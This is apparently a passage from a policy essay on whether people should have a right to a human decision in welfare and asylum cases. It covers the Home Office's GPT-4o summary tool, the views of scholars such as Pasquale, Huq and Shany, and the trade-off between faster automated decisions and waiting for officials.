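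Studies of overrides suggest that the reviewer's knowledge matters. For a time, a fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool caused it to display wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff, who had their own information about each family, were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public used a risk score to help predict defendants' behaviour. They had little to add to what the score already took into account, and their predictions were less accurate than the score's own.

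An official who can telephone claimant A and learn about the hospital is in a similar position to the workers in Allegheny County. An official who sees only two dates and a confirm button is in a worse position than Green and Chen's volunteers, because she could not discover the mistake from anything on her screen.

Green, who studies technology and public policy, later examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign to them. The policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, and the official overseeing the tool may take the blame. Before an agency uses a tool, Green would require it to show that the tool suits the decision and to give evidence that its officials can oversee the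 tool as planned. The agency would therefore have to estimate the formula's c and r in advance. This demand is reasonable, and it would be fair to apply it to officials who work without software too, since agencies seldom know how often those officials are wrong either.

### Asylum summaries and missing staff

Caseworkers in Britain's Home Office decide asylum claims themselves, but a language model now shapes what many of them read. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by Open Rights Group, which wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions, draws on ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests collected over six months. The department has two tools built on GPT-4o. One summarises asylum interviews, and the other answers questions about conditions and policy in applicants' home countries. In the Home Office's pilot of the summary tool, 9 percent of the summaries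 were inaccurate or left something out, and the department removed them from the trial. Of the caseworkers in the pilot, 23 percent were not fully confident in the tool.

Every asylum caseworker has had the summarising tool since April 2026. Open Rights Group found that sample checks had found a higher error rate than the pilot, and that Home Office experts had checked 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI to summarise their cases.

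The 0.3 percent refers to checks by specialists. Caseworkers may also compare summaries with the interview transcripts. How often they do so matters more, but the findings do not establish it. If a summary leaves out that the police arrested an applicant's brother, a caseworker who relies on it can think hard about the claim and take full responsibility for the result, but still decide on the wrong facts. A right to a human decision does not protect the applicant from this, because a human made the decision. She could have spotted the omission quickly if somebody had shown her the summary. A legal opinion that the group commissioned suggests that denying applicants the chance to correct such errors may breach data protection law.

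Careful human review also needs staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because after cutbacks "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about AI agents in IT work, not decisions on food benefits, and he wanted the agents to have as few privileges as possible. But agencies that decide claims face similar budget limits. One official would need about a year to review 10,000 files at ten minutes each, and at an hour each the same work would take six officials a year.

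Courts have sometimes accepted very brief human review. Pasquale recounts a 2003 American case about an immigration appeals board, one of whose members had decided more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. The court upheld the board's procedure because it thought a high caseload justified some shortcuts. A statute that promises human review without specifying how much time or authority the reviewer must have could allow equally hurried decisions.

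### Which decisions to reserve

Among the scholars who have proposed something better, Pasquale would reserve the most decisions for humans. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), he argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people dealing with the state should be able to explain their case, get a judgment from a human being, receive an explanation of it, and appeal. He points out that the US Supreme Court has required notice and a chance to reply even before a school suspends a pupil for ten days. He found no decision by a final court on whether a human must do the listening, but he thinks the requirement is implicit because all the cases involved humans facing other humans. That is weak support, because the judges in those cases were never asked to consider a machine.

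Engin and colleagues propose a narrower "non-delegable core" of decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a human must take part in making these decisions, and that later review is not enough. They answer the objection that people wrote the rules the machine applies by arguing that writing a rule does not amount to deciding the cases it could not settle. This works for claimant B, whose case depends on how much to expect of a carer, but not for claimant A, whose hospital stay the regulation plainly excuses. They also reject having one AI system check another, because the chain of responsibility gets longer but still does not end with a person.

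The core may be larger than it looks. Any benefit could be somebody's last protection against losing her home, perhaps for good, so the test of irreversible consequences could cover all four variants of the late report. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in welfare for others to draw. Their insistence that an official be present at the moment of decision is also open to question. If the agency keeps paying claimant B until an official has read her objection, that official answers for the refusal before it hurts anyone, and it is hard to see what the official's presence a month earlier would have added. People could defer to machines more as the machines improve, as Engin and colleagues worry, but an official who is present from the start can defer too.

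Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq's proposal is closer to Pasquale's than it sounds, because he would keep machines away from decisions for which there is too little data, nothing measurable to predict, or an ethical question to answer. B's case raises an ethical question, so in 2020 Huq would have left it to an official. He did not expect machines to handle such questions in the foreseeable future, but that is harder to assume now that language models can at least discuss them.

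Huq also prefers frequent audits to safeguards that depend on individuals coming forward. Audits could help people like claimant A who are too ill to complain. However, calibration is weak as an individual right because even if the agency proves that its program is right in 98 percent of cases, A may still be among the other 2 percent.

Huq does see one indirect benefit in requiring human officials, because they slow the state down. Software makes a power easy to use, and an agency that needs a person to approve every fraud accusation will probably make fewer of them. Huq considers this a reason to design some institutions around human decisions, but not a sufficient reason to give each individual a right to one.

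In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl also concludes that the right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to protect human agency before, after and above the loop instead. For the late report, this could mean that claimants and front-line staff test the form before the agency uses it, that A can contest the result afterwards, and that somebody monitors the whole system and can switch it off. Early testing is particularly promising, because someone who had been in hospital might have noticed the missing field before anybody lost a benefit. His verdict on Article 22 may be premature, because the SCHUFA ruling came only at the end of 2023.

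The legal scholar Yuval Shany is more hopeful, arguing in *From digital rights to international human rights* that the right is well on its way to becoming a universal human right, which everyone would have, nobody could lose and every state would have to protect. Versions of it appear in a Chinese law of 2021, in an African Union convention that came into force in 2023 and in several American states' consumer laws. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), Shany says that his criteria for new rights mostly describe how lawmakers have justified such rights in the past. Growing support therefore suggests that the right may be adopted, but it does not settle Huq's question of whether it should be.

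These laws also agree less than a list of countries suggests. Some ban certain automated decisions, others let people opt out, and others allow an appeal. A Council of Europe convention from 2018 protects people only from solely automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration", and an agency might say that a language model which processed B's letter had considered her views. *The right to human decision*, a conference paper from 2026, adds that the difference between a human and an AI decision is not always clear and will become less so. It is already hard to say which kind the asylum caseworker makes when she uses a GPT-4o summary.

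### Whether a claimant may choose the machine

Claimant A would rather type her explanation than describe her illness at a counter. If she has a right to a human decision, it matters whether she can decline it. Pasquale imagines a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they let it search their social media for signs that they are fit for work and accept that a machine-learning program may end their benefit with no appeal. He argues that courts should refuse to enforce such bargains because people in desperate need can't be expected to weigh a distant risk properly, and nobody can weigh the risk of a program whose workings are secret.

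He also thinks these bargains harm people who turn them down, through a process economists call unravelling. When a few job applicants put their grades on their CVs, they gain a little. Once most do, employers suspect the rest of hiding something, so nearly everyone has to follow. In the same way, officials might start to wonder why a claimant is so keen to keep her appeal.

Claimant A's choice is different, because nobody pays her for it and she can still go to an official if the program refuses her. Most of Pasquale's objections disappear if the choice is free and reversible, and if the agency never treats a request for an official as a sign of fraud. Some pressure to use the program would remain, because if nine in ten claimants chose it, managers would be tempted to cut the number of officials, and claimants who wanted an official would wait longer. The agency would therefore have to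 employ enough officials to handle those requests.

EU law takes a similar middle course by letting a person who explicitly consents to an automated decision still obtain human intervention. Huq questions whether welfare agencies could rely on consent as private companies do. A claimant's consent means little if she thinks refusing will delay the benefits that pay her rent.

Shany's view also doesn't imply that claimants must see an official even if they don't want to. The right could work like the vote, which people in most democracies can't sell but may choose not to use. The non-delegable core seems to allow less choice, because its purpose is to make the state's use of power legitimate, not to suit the claimant. If a program restored A's benefit at her own request, Engin and colleagues might have to say that the decision was improper, and it would be hard to persuade her of that.

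### Two years or today

Delay makes the choice harder. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese suggests that many people would prefer an automated system to one that keeps them waiting for years, and that they may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. He mentions eBay's automated dispute tool, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. Claimants have more at stake than shoppers, but they also suffer more from waiting. Pasquale sees the same delays as a danger, because a state that has let its queues grow can present replacing officials with machines as a favor to claimants.

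Suppose 100 people are entitled to a benefit but not yet receiving it. Officials take two years to decide and wrongly refuse four of them. A program decides today and wrongly refuses eight. If only officials may decide, the 100 people wait a total of 2,400 months. If the program decides first and all eight ask for an official to review their cases, the total wait is 192 months, and most of the eight should eventually get their money. Even if half of the eight never ask, about as many people lose the benefit for good as under officials alone, and 92 people are paid two years earlier. Respect for the applicants would be hard to defend as a reason to make all 100 wait.

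The answer changes for someone who already receives the benefit. If the agency keeps paying claimant B until an official decides, a two-year wait does her no immediate harm, whereas an automated refusal could leave her without this month's rent. But if she loses after two years, the agency might ask her to repay what she received while waiting, which at $900 a month would be $21,600.

In asylum cases, a wrong refusal can send somebody back to persecution, which no later review can undo, but waiting two years for a decision is also a hardship. A program that could grant claims but not refuse them would spare applicants with the strongest claims the wait and leave every possible refusal to an official, as the American software for survivors' pensions does. It would grant some claims by mistake, and many more if applicants learned its criteria.

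A government partly controls how long claimants wait. If software approves the easy claims, officials have more time for the rest, unless the treasury takes the saving. A legal time limit on human review would help to prevent that. The British Act already lets ministers regulate how and when people must be able to obtain human intervention, so they could give the agency 30 days to answer a claimant who asks for an official.
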